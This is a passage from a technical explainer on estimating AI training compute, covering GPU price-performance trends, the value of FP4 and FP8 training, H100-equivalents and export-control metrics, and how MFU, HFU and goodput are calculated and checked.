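| Cheapest GPUs at active prices, to 2020 | FP32 | – | 5.1 years |
| Same | FP16, ordinary | – | 3.0 years |
| Same | FP16, multiply-add | – | 1.4 years |
| 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | FP32 | 2.3 years | 2.5 years |
| 91 of these | FP16 | 2.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 47 machine-learning chips, 2010–2023 | FP32 | 2.3 years | 2.1 years |
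| 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | FP32 or TF32 | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| Same | FP16 | 1.4 years | 2.0 years |

Speed grew much faster in the Nvidia data than in Epoch AI's, but most of the difference disappears after adjusting for price. Release prices of Nvidia's data-centre chips rose by about 15% a year, so FP32 speed per dollar doubled every two and a half years in both datasets. The per-dollar figures are less reliable than the speed figures, because Del Sozzo and colleagues could not find a reliable price for about a third of the chips.

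Del Sozzo and colleagues mainly criticize "Huang's law", a claim about the pace of GPU progress named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In a 2024 version of the claim, Nvidia compared 19 TFLOP/s in FP16 for its 2016 P100 with 20,000 TFLOP/s in FP4 with sparsity for the B200, and reported a thousandfold gain in eight years. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this comparison mixes formats and can't predict future progress, because the number of bits can't keep falling. The change from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of about 4, and sparsity for another 2. Without them, the gain is about 130-fold, which is still a doubling every 1.1 years but includes the gains from adding tensor cores and from using two dies instead of one.

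The objection is sound, though Del Sozzo and colleagues also mix formats somewhat. They use FP32 rates in place of FP16 rates before 2016, so their FP16 trend includes the gain from 16-bit hardware. They also count TF32 as FP32, although TF32 has the same 10 fraction bits as FP16 and is about seven times as fast as ordinary FP32 on an H100. Their 1.7-year doubling time for "FP32" therefore partly reflects a switch to shorter numbers in 2020.

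The opposite choice is to stay with FP32 throughout. Our World in Data's chart *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses Epoch AI's data to show theoretical peak FP32 performance per dollar of purchase price, and warns that AI training normally uses faster, lower-precision arithmetic. The H100's FP16 tensor rate is about 15 times the FP32 rate used in such a series. Older chips had no such advantage, so the chart understates both how much training compute a dollar buys now and how fast that amount has grown.

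### What a 4-bit operation is worth

A chip that does four times as many operations is four times as useful only if each operation contributes as much to the result. Researchers can test this by training the same model in two formats and comparing the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports one experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter model in which the loss was 2.169 with BF16 and 2.189 with NVFP4, a gap of about 0.9%.

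*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* describes 8-bit (FP8) training as widely adopted and uses it as the standard FP4 has to match. The table gives the main results for NVFP4.

| Model | Training tokens | Compared with | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12B (2025) | 10 trillion | FP8 | under 1% for most of the run, just over 1.5% near the end |
| 8B (2025) | 1 trillion | BF16 | about 1.5% |
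| 1.3B (2026) | 60 billion | BF16 | 0.94%, or 0.59% with an added correction |
| 8B, newer recipe (2026) | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 1.2% |
| 30B with 3B active, newer recipe (2026) | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 0.81% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | checkpoints at 5, 10 and 16 trillion | BF16 for a further 74 billion | under 0.4% on average |

The newer recipe, from *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026), combines techniques from several earlier methods. It cut the gap by 0.24 percentage points on the 8B model and 0.36 on the 30B model, well beyond the variation between repeated runs. But with every linear layer of the 8B model in FP4, training broke down after 300 billion tokens. Keeping the last 15% of the network in BF16 prevented this. The ranking of recipes also kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, which is a reason to put less weight on the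 1.3B result.

The gap between FP4 and BF16 training seems to shrink as models grow. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports a gap under 1% for a model with 3 billion active parameters (those it uses for any one token) and under 0.6% for one with 8 billion. The reported gap is smaller still for Ultra, the largest Nemotron 3 model, but it comes from an easier test. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) explains that NVIDIA took checkpoints from the 4-bit run and continued training them in BF16, so the comparison models had learned nearly everything in FP4. For two of the three checkpoints, the gap was still widening when the test ended. A model trained in BF16 from the start might have been further ahead.

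These gaps allow a rough estimate of how much an FP4 operation is worth relative to a BF16 one. NVIDIA also trained the 8B model in MXFP4, which gave a loss gap of about 2.5%, compared with 1.5% for NVFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4's loss. If closing each further percentage point takes the same proportional increase, NVFP4 would need about 60% more tokens to match BF16, and an FP4 operation would be worth about 0.6 of a BF16 one. With a gap of 0.4%, it would be worth nearly 0.9. These estimates extrapolate from a single measurement, and closing a percentage point probably takes a larger increase in tokens for larger models with longer training, where the loss falls more slowly.

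On these numbers, FP4 still has an advantage over BF16 for training. The speedup of 2.7 calculated above shrinks to 1.7 at an exchange rate of 0.6, and to 2.4 at 0.9. FP4's advantage over FP8 is much less certain. NVIDIA's FP8 model ran at up to twice the BF16 rate and kept only three of its 62 blocks in BF16, which would make it about 1.9 times as fast as a BF16 model, before accounting for FP8's own loss gap.

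Someone who cares more about task performance than loss could reasonably value FP4 more highly. The 12B model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for its FP8 counterpart, although it did worse on coding (56.7% against 59.5%). Nemotron 3 Super has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, according to the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026). *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that when NVIDIA tried switching the model to an 8-bit format after 19 trillion tokens, the loss improved but task accuracy did not, so NVIDIA kept NVFP4 for the whole run.

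Researchers have also tried to predict the exchange rate. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) treats a model trained in low precision as equivalent to a smaller one trained in high precision. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) gives one formula of this kind for the effective number of parameters:

**effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³**

Here N is the actual number of parameters, P is the number of bits and γ is a constant that researchers fit to experiments. If γ were 2 bits, a value invented for illustration, a model trained in 8 bits would act as if it had 95% of its parameters. With 4 bits it would have 65%, and with 3 bits 47%. The loss grows faster as the number of bits falls. The 2024 paper suggests that the move to shorter formats may have to stop before going below 4 bits, because models would have to be more than four times larger to compensate.

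That paper also concluded that the best precision generally doesn't depend on the size of the computing budget. Later papers reached different conclusions. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that the earlier kind of law fitted floating-point training poorly, and that in low-precision training, more data makes a model worse beyond a certain point. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* found that the damage from low precision grows with the number of tokens and that the best precision rises with the budget. *Quartet* (2025) is more favourable to FP4, estimating that 4-bit training might have been the best choice for models similar to Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If the best precision rises with the budget, the largest training runs, which matter most to forecasters, would be the last to benefit from FP4.

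### Putting formats on one scale

The simplest way to combine formats is to count every operation equally, as OpenAI did. To compare stocks of chips, analysts often use H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak rate by the H100's peak in the same format. In dense FP16, an A100 is 312/989 = 0.32 of an H100 and a B200 is 2,250/989 = 2.3. In FP64, the B200 is 40/67 = 0.6, so whether a chip counts as more or less than one H100 can depend on the format.

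FP4 also makes H100-equivalents ambiguous, because the H100 has no FP4 hardware. The H100's highest rate is 1,980 TFLOP/s, in 8-bit arithmetic. A B300 does 4,500 TFLOP/s in FP8, which makes it 2.3 H100-equivalents, but its FP4 rate of 14,000 TFLOP/s would make it 7.1. A data centre with 100,000 B300s could therefore be reported as having 230,000 or 710,000 H100-equivalents, and readers need to know the format to interpret either figure.

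US export controls on AI chips use a measure that weights each operation by its length. Del Sozzo and colleagues give the formula for total processing performance, or TPP:

**TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-adds per second × bits per number**

The H100 can do about 495 trillion dense multiply-adds per second in FP16, and 990 trillion with 8-bit numbers:

16 bits: 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840

8 bits: 2 × 990 × 8 = 15,840

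The two results agree because halving the number of bits exactly doubles the rate. If a chip's formats give different results, the highest one counts. Under the first rules, from October 2022, a chip needed a licence for export to China if its TPP was at least 4,800 and its links to other chips were fast enough. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold, and the A100's, at 312 × 16 = 4,992, is just above it.

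Weighting by bit length removes most, but not all, of the ambiguity between formats. The B300 has a TPP of 4,500 × 8 = 36,000 in FP8 and 14,000 × 4 = 56,000 in FP4. In December 2025 the US agreed to let approved customers abroad buy the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 (15,840). Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that this cut the gap between the best chip available in the US and the best one available for export from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. The 3.54 is 56,000/15,840, so it depends on the B300's unusually fast FP4. In FP8 the gap would be 2.3-fold.

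In TPP, an FP4 operation also counts as a quarter of an FP16 one. That may be a reasonable guide to the hardware it needs, but the training results suggest it is worth 0.6 to 0.9 of an FP16 operation. Counting all operations equally probably gives a better estimate of how much useful training a chip can do, as long as the run keeps its sensitive layers in a longer format.

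## Utilization: the share of peak that is achieved

Large language models have mostly trained at between a fifth and a half of their chips' 16-bit peak. Differences between models and machines explain much of that range, but some of it comes from how people calculate utilization.

### Why training runs below peak

Memory is one of the main limits. *Chopper* (2025), a study of training inefficiency, gives AMD's MI300X chip a peak of 1.3 PFLOP/s (1.3 × 10^15 operations per second) and a memory bandwidth of 5.3 terabytes a second. The ratio is

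1.3 × 10^15 / 5.3 × 10^12 ≈ 245 FLOP per byte

If a program does fewer than 245 operations for each byte it moves to or from memory, the arithmetic units have to wait. Engineers call this comparison the roofline model. Here it is for three operations on 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each:

| Operation | FLOP per byte | Highest possible speed, TFLOP/s | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices | 1,365 | 1,300 | 100% |
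| Multiply a 100 × 4,096 matrix by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | 95 | 505 | 39% |
| Add two matrices | 0.17 | 0.9 | 0.07% |

The second row resembles the work in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. Each expert receives only some of the tokens, so it multiplies smaller matrices than a conventional "dense" model does.

Simple steps like the addition in the third row make up a tiny share of the operations but a large share of the time. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that matrix multiplications account for 99.8% of the FLOPs in a transformer layer, the building block of language models. But in NVIDIA's measurements for *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), they took only about 70% of the execution time in Llama 3 405B,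 a dense model, and under 50% in DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model. The GPU may also sit idle between steps while the host computer prepares its next instruction.

Even a single large matrix multiplication can fall well short of the published peak. Pedersen and colleagues ran one continuously on an H100 and found that power and temperature limits held the clock to an average of 1,352 MHz. The published peak assumes 1,830 MHz, so the chip could not have exceeded 74% of that peak. *LLMQ* (2025), a study of training on cheaper GPUs, reports about 270 TFLOP/s on an L40S, whose official peak is 362. The same test reached 103% of the official peak on an RTX 4090 and 108% on a 5060 Ti, presumably because those cards ran faster than their rated clock speeds.

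Large models also need many GPUs, which have to exchange data. If a model's experts are on different GPUs, each token has to be sent to its experts and back. NVIDIA found that this communication could take up to 60% of DeepSeek-V3's training time without optimization. Programs can communicate and calculate at the same time, but both use the same chip's resources. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, found that overlapping them can slow the calculations by more time than it saves.

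Another loss comes from splitting a model into stages. Developers can put successive layers on different GPUs, which then work like an assembly line. The last GPU has nothing to do until the first piece of work reaches it, and the first GPU runs out of work before the last one finishes. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a formula for this idle time, known as the pipeline bubble:

**idle time / working time = (P − 1) / (V × M)**

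P is the number of GPUs in the line, M is the number of pieces each batch of training data is divided into, and V is the number of slices of the model on each GPU. With 16 GPUs in a line, 32 pieces and one slice per GPU, the ratio of idle time to computing time is 15/32, or 47%, so the GPUs are idle for about a third of the total time. With four slices per GPU, the ratio falls to 12%, but the GPUs have to communicate more often.

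Adding GPUs can lower utilization by leaving each line of GPUs with fewer pieces of a batch to process. When Meta went from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs, it kept the batch size constant, so each line had half as much data to process per batch. Utilization fell from 43% to 41%.

Some utilization is lost by accident. Pedersen and colleagues describe a robotics model on 256 H100s whose developers had left a debugging option on. The option made the GPUs wait for extra checks every time they communicated, and utilization rose 2.5-fold once the developers removed it.

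### MFU and HFU

Google's 2022 paper on its PaLM language model popularized the usual measure, model FLOPs utilization:

**MFU = (tokens per second × model FLOP per token) / (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)**

Model FLOP are the operations that the model mathematically requires, regardless of how the program carries them out. Training a transformer with N parameters takes about 6N model FLOP per token. The forward pass takes one multiply-add per parameter, or 2N operations, and the backward pass takes twice as many because it calculates two sets of gradients. For a mixture-of-experts model, N includes only the parameters that each token uses.

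LLaMA, which Meta trained on A100s in 2023, makes a good example. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) quotes Meta's figure of about 380 tokens per second per GPU for the 65-billion-parameter version. The A100's 16-bit peak is 312 TFLOP/s, so

380 × 6 × 65 × 10^9 = 1.48 × 10^14 FLOP/s

1.48 × 10^14 / 3.12 × 10^14 = 47.5%

The paper gives 49.46%. The difference comes from attention, the part of a transformer that compares tokens with each other. These comparisons don't involve parameters, so 6N leaves them out. They take about 12 × layers × width × sequence length operations per token. LLaMA 65B has 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and sequences of 2,048 tokens, so attention adds 1.6 × 10^10 operations to the 3.9 × 10^11 from the parameters. Including them gives the paper's 49.46%.

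Attention makes up a larger share of the operations in small models with long sequences. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) uses the same kind of formula for an 8-billion-parameter model with sequences of 8,192 tokens, where attention makes up 22% of the operations. Two developers could therefore report noticeably different MFUs for the same run if only one of them counted attention.

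Hardware FLOPs utilization, or HFU, has the same denominator but counts every operation that the chips execute:

**HFU = (tokens per second × executed FLOP per token) / (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)**

HFU and MFU differ mainly because of recomputation. A program normally stores intermediate results from the forward pass for use in the backward pass. If they don't fit in memory, the program can discard them and recompute them when they are needed. Recomputing everything adds a second forward pass, which raises the total from 6N to 8N FLOP per token and makes HFU a third higher than MFU.

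*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) compares full recomputation with a method that repeats only part of the attention calculation and divides some of the other work among GPUs. It gives the new method's MFU and HFU on A100s. The figures for full recomputation in this table follow from the paper's iteration times, assuming 8N operations per token.

| Parameters | MFU, full recomputation | MFU, new method | HFU, full recomputation | HFU, new method |
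|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 billion | 32% | 42% | 43% | 44% |
| 175 billion | 39% | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| 530 billion | 43% | 56% | 58% | 57% |
| 1 trillion | 43% | 56% | 57% | 57% |

HFU is almost the same for both methods because the chips were equally busy. But the new method trained the models about 30% faster, and only MFU reflects that.

An estimator who works out a training run's size from its parameter and token counts should therefore use MFU to calculate the cost. Multiplying GPU time by peak speed and HFU gives the number of operations the chips executed, which can be a third more than the model needed. Recomputation is still used, especially for the largest models. In a test by Tao and colleagues, recomputing every block of a mixture-of-experts model cut peak memory use by about a quarter and throughput by about a fifth.

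### Failures and idle time

MFU normally covers only the time when training is under way, so it excludes time that a run loses to failures and time when a cluster has no job to run.

Large runs fail often because the GPUs work in step, so one broken GPU can stop all of them. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B, or one every 2.8 hours, and 419 of them were unplanned. The run still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs. If failures had risen from that rate in proportion to the number of GPUs, the Llama 3 run would have stopped about every half hour.

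Other runs have lost much more. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) describes a run that should have taken about 25 days at its MFU but took about 57. Multiplying the GPU time by the MFU would have overestimated the operations by a factor of 2.3.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, gives enough detail to follow these losses through a whole run. Reflection trained Beam, a mixture-of-experts model, on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 GPUs over 21.9 days, and it reports goodput separately from MFU. Goodput is the share of elapsed time spent on training steps that contributed to the final model, so it excludes restarts and any work lost in a crash.

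| Measure | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|
| MFU at steady speed | 21% |
| MFU averaged over all executed steps | 18% |
| Average MFU × 77% goodput | 14% |
| The same, counting all 72 GPUs in each rack | 12% |

Average MFU was below the steady rate because the run recovered from interruptions 103 times and regained speed slowly. A typical restart took about ten minutes to produce its first training step and another 34 to reach 90% of full speed. Reflection counts the first delay against goodput and the second against MFU, so an estimate that combined the steady 21% MFU with the 77% goodput would leave out the second delay.

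The token count gives a second estimate of utilization. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about 6 × 23.4 × 10^9 × 23.8 × 10^12 = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At their peak, 6,144 GPUs could have done 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 21.9 days. Utilization was therefore about 13%, close to the 14% in the table.

The last row matters to whoever pays for the hardware. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, but Reflection used 64 for the main job and kept eight as spares. The spares ran less important work in the meantime, so only part of their cost should be charged to Beam. It is similarly debatable whether to count the 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for something else. The 77% goodput figure counts them as lost time. Without them, the run lasted 20.2 days and goodput was about 83%.

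Time when a GPU has no job belongs under the seconds of use in the cost formula. The "GPU utilization" shown by monitoring software is not MFU. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that this reading can stay high while MFU drops, if the GPU is busy but waiting for memory. A reading of 95% therefore does not mean that the GPU is achieving 95% of peak FLOP/s.

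### Measured rates

Epoch AI published some of the earliest utilization measurements made for estimating AI compute. For these, Marius Hobbhahn trained 13 image-recognition networks on a P100, a 2016 Nvidia GPU. Most had a utilization between 30% and 75%. Two had less than 4%, which he attributed to his profiler, the program that counted the operations. In one network, it had counted a single operation 16 times.

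Hobbhahn's range also depends on the number format. He counted each multiply-add as one operation, although Nvidia counts it as two when calculating peak speed. He argued that this cancelled out because PyTorch, the software he used, had switched to half precision and so doubled the available speed. If the networks ran in single precision, the true rates would be twice as high, with an impossible maximum of 150%. The measurements show that one GPU can achieve a substantial share of its peak but don't establish a precise rate.

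The published rates that Epoch AI collected to support its suggested defaults of 30% and 40% included about 25% for GPT-3, 39% for Google's GShard and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. Later figures for language models cover a similar range:

| Training run or benchmark | Hardware | MFU in 16-bit formats |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B (2023) | 2,048 A100s | 49% |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 8,192 H100s | 43% |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 16,384 H100s | 41% |
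| Llama 3 405B, sequences of 131,072 tokens (2024) | 16,384 H100s | 38% |
| Qwen3-235B, NVIDIA benchmark (2026) | 256 H100s | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3, NVIDIA benchmark (2026) | 256 GB200s | 34% |
| Beam, steady speed (2026) | 6,144 GB300s | 21% |

The first four rows are dense models and the last three are mixtures of experts, which probably explains most of the decline. NVIDIA's benchmarks forced the models to send equal numbers of tokens to every expert, so ordinary training would be somewhat less efficient. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average MFU of around 21% and a maximum of 31% for another recent language model on up to 512 GPUs.

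A mixture-of-experts model can cost less per token than a dense model of the same size, even with a lower MFU. Beam has 501 billion parameters in total, and a dense model that size would need about 21 times as many operations per token. Even at twice Beam's MFU, the dense model would cost about ten times as much per token.

Utilization also falls in the later stages of training. EngGPT2's MFU dropped to about 8% in a stage that used more complicated rules about which tokens could attend to each other. Beam's was 13.7% with sequences of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with 512,000. Part of Beam's drop may occur because Reflection's count of operations leaves out attention, which made up only about 2% of the operations in pretraining but becomes a larger share as sequences get longer.

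Developers may be more likely to publish their MFU when it is high. When Nvidia reviewed a group of its own clusters, training MFU averaged about 20% over two weeks, below the 35–50% it considered healthy. Only about a fifth of the workloads reported their MFU. For a large, well-run training job, 40% is a reasonable assumption if the model is dense, while 20% to 35% fits recent mixture-of-experts models better. The 33% that OpenAI assumed in 2018 is still a plausible middle value for 16-bit training.

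### Checking MFU against hardware counters

MFU is only as accurate as the FLOP count behind it. Pedersen and colleagues tested reported MFUs against a measure that needs no such count. Nvidia's chips record how often their tensor cores are active, and this gives what the researchers call overall FLOP utilization, or OFU:

**OFU = share of clock cycles with active tensor cores × (actual clock speed / maximum clock speed)**

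OFU typically differed from the true utilization by one to three percentage points on single matrix multiplications with a known number of operations. Much of the error came from padding. GPUs process matrices in tiles of fixed size, and if a matrix doesn't fill the last tile, the tensor cores multiply zeros. OFU counts these multiplications as well as recomputation, so it is closer to HFU than to MFU.

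The researchers then compared the two measures on 608 training jobs that ran at Nvidia in August and September 2025, each on 8 to 5,888 H100s. MFU averaged 25.1% and OFU averaged 25.0%, but the two were only moderately correlated across individual jobs (r = 0.53).

The researchers examined the jobs with the largest disagreements and found two errors in how Megatron-LM, the training software, calculated MFU. One affected a model that compressed its data from 2,048 numbers per token to 512 before sending it to the experts. The software counted operations as if the experts worked on all 2,048. It reported an MFU of 54%, which made the job look like one of the best in the fleet, while OFU was 26%. With the correct count, MFU was 18%.

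The other error affected models that combined several types of layer. The software treated every layer as attention followed by a dense network, and reported an MFU of 24.5% for a job with an OFU of 15.6%. After the developers fixed this, runs of a similar model had an MFU of about 18% and an OFU of just under 19%.

Leaving out the 82 jobs with these errors raised the correlation to 0.78. This figure probably overstates the agreement slightly, because the researchers looked for mistakes only where the two measures disagreed. Both errors inflated MFU, so the true average across the 608 jobs must have been below 25.1%.

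The third disagreement looks more like a difference between MFU and HFU than an omission in the FLOP formula, which is how Pedersen and colleagues describe it. A video-generating model on 256 GB200s had a reported MFU of 26% and an OFU of 34%. The software had not counted recomputation, and adding it raised the reported figure to 33%. By the standard definition, 26% was the correct MFU and 33% was the HFU.

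### Which peak to divide by

An H100 that achieves 400 TFLOP/s is at 40% of its 16-bit peak of 989, but 20% of its 8-bit peak of 1,979. NVIDIA's DeepSeek-V3 benchmark achieved 368 TFLOP/s per H100 with FP8 training, which is 19% of the FP8 peak. Someone who divided by the more familiar 16-bit peak would get 37% and might conclude that the run was nearly as efficient as Llama 3's.

This table gives more benchmarks from NVIDIA and one from Tao and colleagues, who trained a model with 1.2 trillion parameters on 512 GPUs:

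| Model and training format | GPU | Achieved TFLOP/s | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, FP8 | H100 | 368 | 37% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3, FP8 | GB200 | 1,048 | 42% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3, BF16 | GB200 | 857 | 34% | – |
| Qwen3-235B, BF16 | H100 | 320 | 32% | – |
| Qwen3-235B, BF16 | GB200 | 750 | 30% | – |
| 1.2-trillion-parameter model, FP8 | B300 | 858 | 38% | 19% |

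Switching from BF16 to FP8 made DeepSeek-V3 train 22% faster on the GB200. Utilization rose from 34% to 42% when measured against the BF16 peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s, but fell to 21% when measured against the FP8 peak of 5,000 TFLOP/s. Both figures are correct, and both give the same cost if the estimator multiplies each by its own peak, since either product is about 1,050 TFLOP/s. Multiplying 42% by the FP8 peak instead would double the estimated speed and halve the estimated cost.

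Researchers have not agreed on which format's peak to use when calculating utilization. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for training and inference systems, always divides by the BF16 peak. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* does the same for 4-bit training, and notes that its "BF16 MFU" can therefore exceed 100%. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* uses the peak of the format the model trains in.

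A run that mixes formats has no single peak of its own. Pedersen and colleagues calculate an effective peak from the time each format would need at full speed. Suppose half of the operations run in BF16 at a peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s and half in FP4 at 10,000:

1 / (0.5/2,500 + 0.5/10,000) = 4,000 TFLOP/s

If half of a workload's operations have a peak rate of 10,000 TFLOP/s and the other half have a peak rate of 2,500 TFLOP/s, the peak rate for the whole workload is 4,000 TFLOP/s. This is much lower than the simple average of 6,250, because the slower half takes four times as long. A chip that achieves 1,000 TFLOP/s on this workload has a utilization of 25%.

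During a 30-day training run on 6,144 GB200s, the developers sometimes switched from a mixture of BF16, FP8 and FP4 to BF16 alone while looking for faults. Operations per second stayed roughly constant, but MFU rose because its denominator, the effective peak, was lower. Each operation would have cost about the same before and after the switch.

The peak can be uncertain even when the format is clear. Reflection used a peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s for its GPUs, which sit in racks of 72. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* uses 2,500 TFLOP/s for GPUs in a system of that size. With the higher figure, Beam's steady MFU would be 19% instead of 21%.

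### Does peak exceed real speed by a constant factor?

AI Impacts had some evidence for its 2017 assumption that peak speeds exceed real ones by a roughly constant factor. PassMark's benchmark scores, which measure actual rather than theoretical speed, rose tenfold per dollar every 12 years, within the 10 to 16 years that AI Impacts had found for the same improvement in peak speed per dollar. However, PassMark's tests are not neural network training, and the range is wide enough to hide a gradual change in utilization.

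NVIDIA's benchmarks allow a closer test because they include the same model on two generations of chip. Qwen3-235B in BF16 achieved 32% of peak on the H100 and 30% on the GB200. Peak speed rose 2.5-fold and achieved speed 2.3-fold, so a trend based on peaks would have only slightly overstated the gain. DeepSeek-V3 in FP8 went from 19% to 21%, although the runs used 1,024 of the older chips and only 256 of the newer ones. The assumption holds fairly well when the model and number format stay the same and engineers tune the software for each chip.

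Peak FLOP/s stops tracking training speed when the numeric format changes. The GB200's peak doubles from BF16 to FP8, but DeepSeek-V3 trained only 22% faster in FP8. A price trend that switched from the BF16 peak to the FP8 peak would therefore overstate the gain in training speed by a factor of 1.6. AI Impacts mostly avoided this error in 2017 by using single precision throughout, but studies that follow the fastest available format do not avoid it.

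The assumption also fails when the kind of model changes. Training achieved 49% of the 16-bit peak for LLaMA 65B, 41% for Llama 3 405B, which was larger and used eight times as many GPUs, and 21% for Beam. From LLaMA to Beam, the achieved speed per chip roughly tripled, from about 154 to 473 TFLOP/s, while the peak rose sevenfold. But the models also differed in what they could accomplish with a given number of operations, so the smaller rise in achieved speed doesn't mean that progress was slower than it seemed.

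Memory bandwidth may lower utilization more gradually, from one generation of chips to the next. The A100 can read about 2 terabytes a second (Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* gives 2 gigabytes, which a commenter corrected), so it must do about 156 operations per byte to reach its 16-bit peak. The H100 must do about 300. A calculation with 200 operations per byte could run at full speed on an A100 but at only two-thirds of peak on an H100. The Qwen3 results suggest that engineers have so far offset most of this effect, at least between the H100 and the GB200.

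Changes in utilization matter less over longer trends. If peak speed per dollar grew tenfold over a decade while utilization fell from 50% to 25%, achieved speed per dollar would grow only fivefold, and its doubling time would be 4.3 years instead of 3. If peak speed per dollar grew by many factors of ten over several decades, the same halving would barely affect the trend. Within one number format, well-run training has achieved roughly 20% to 55% of peak, so the total error from assuming a constant ratio is probably less than a factor of three.

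## Counting the operations in a training run

One way to estimate the number of operations in a training run is to calculate how many the chips performed, using a known or assumed utilization rate. Another is to count the operations the model needed, which requires no knowledge of the chips. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) used both methods. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, credit OpenAI with introducing them, and Epoch AI and European regulators have since adopted them.

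OpenAI tried to count the operations each system had actually used, rather than the number its hardware could have done in theory. It counted each addition and each multiplication as one operation, regardless of numeric precision, which it admitted makes "FLOP" a slight misnomer. It aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. For most systems it counted operations from the model, but for "a significant minority" it had to rely on the hardware. It confirmed most of its figures with the researchers who built the systems.

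### Counting from the model

The operation count works like this:

**training FLOP = multiply-adds per forward pass × 2 × 3 × examples × passes through the data**

The 2 converts multiply-adds into operations. The 3 covers the forward pass and a backward pass that takes about twice as much work.

Some papers give the multiply-adds per forward pass. Otherwise the estimator has to derive them from the design of the network, as OpenAI did for DQN, DeepMind's Atari-playing program. DQN's input is an 84 × 84 image with 3 channels. The first layer moves 16 filters across the image, each 8 × 8, in steps of four pixels, so each filter stops at 20 × 20 positions. At every stop it does one multiply-add per filter entry and channel:

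20 × 20 × 16 × 8 × 8 × 3 = 1.23 million multiply-adds

The other two layers in OpenAI's calculation take 0.66 million each, for a total of 2.55 million. DQN made 5 million updates during training, each on 32 examples, so

2.55 × 10^6 × 2 × 3 × 5 × 10^6 × 32 = 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP

or about 0.00003 petaflop/s-days.

The factor of 3 is an approximation. Epoch AI explains that a network's first layer needs only as many operations in the backward pass as in the forward pass, because there is no earlier layer to send a gradient to, so its factor is 2. DQN's first layer accounts for nearly half of the operations, so using 3 throughout overstates the total by about 19%, which is small compared with the error OpenAI was willing to accept.

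Separate estimates of the compute used to train a model can agree well. OpenAI estimated that training the original Transformer, the 2017 translation model that today's language models descend from, took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, or 7.7 × 10^18 FLOP. Epoch AI added up the operations layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP.

An error in a formula can make an estimate far less accurate than a bad guess about utilization can. Epoch AI's guide includes an invented network whose first layer moves 16 filters, each 5 × 5, across a 400 × 400 image with 5 channels, in steps of two. That layer takes 2 × 200 × 200 × 16 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 1.6 × 10^8 FLOP per image. The guide gives 1.0 × 10^12, which is 6,400 times too many, because it uses the image size in place of the filter size. A table in the same guide has the correct formula, but Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the current documentation for its database of AI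 models, gives the wrong one. Applying the incorrect formula to DQN's first layer would give about 120 times OpenAI's figure.

### Counting from the hardware

When a paper left out too much for an operation count, OpenAI used the chips:

**training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s × seconds × utilization**

It assumed 33% utilization for GPUs and 17% for CPUs, based on its own experience, unless it had more specific information. None of its published examples uses the CPU rate.

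AlexNet shows both methods at work. Its creators trained it for five to six days on two GTX 580s, gaming cards with a peak of 1.58 TFLOP/s:

2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 0.33 = 0.0057 petaflop/s-days

OpenAI gives 0.0058, because it rounded an intermediate result. The operation count starts from 1.2 million images, 90 passes through them and 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image:

1.2 × 10^6 × 90 × 0.75 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 = 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP

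which is 0.0056 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI gives 0.0054, slightly less than its own inputs imply. The published figures differ by 7% and the recalculated ones by 2%. Such close agreement must be partly luck, since "five to six days" alone leaves an uncertainty of 9% in either direction.

### What utilization would make the methods agree?

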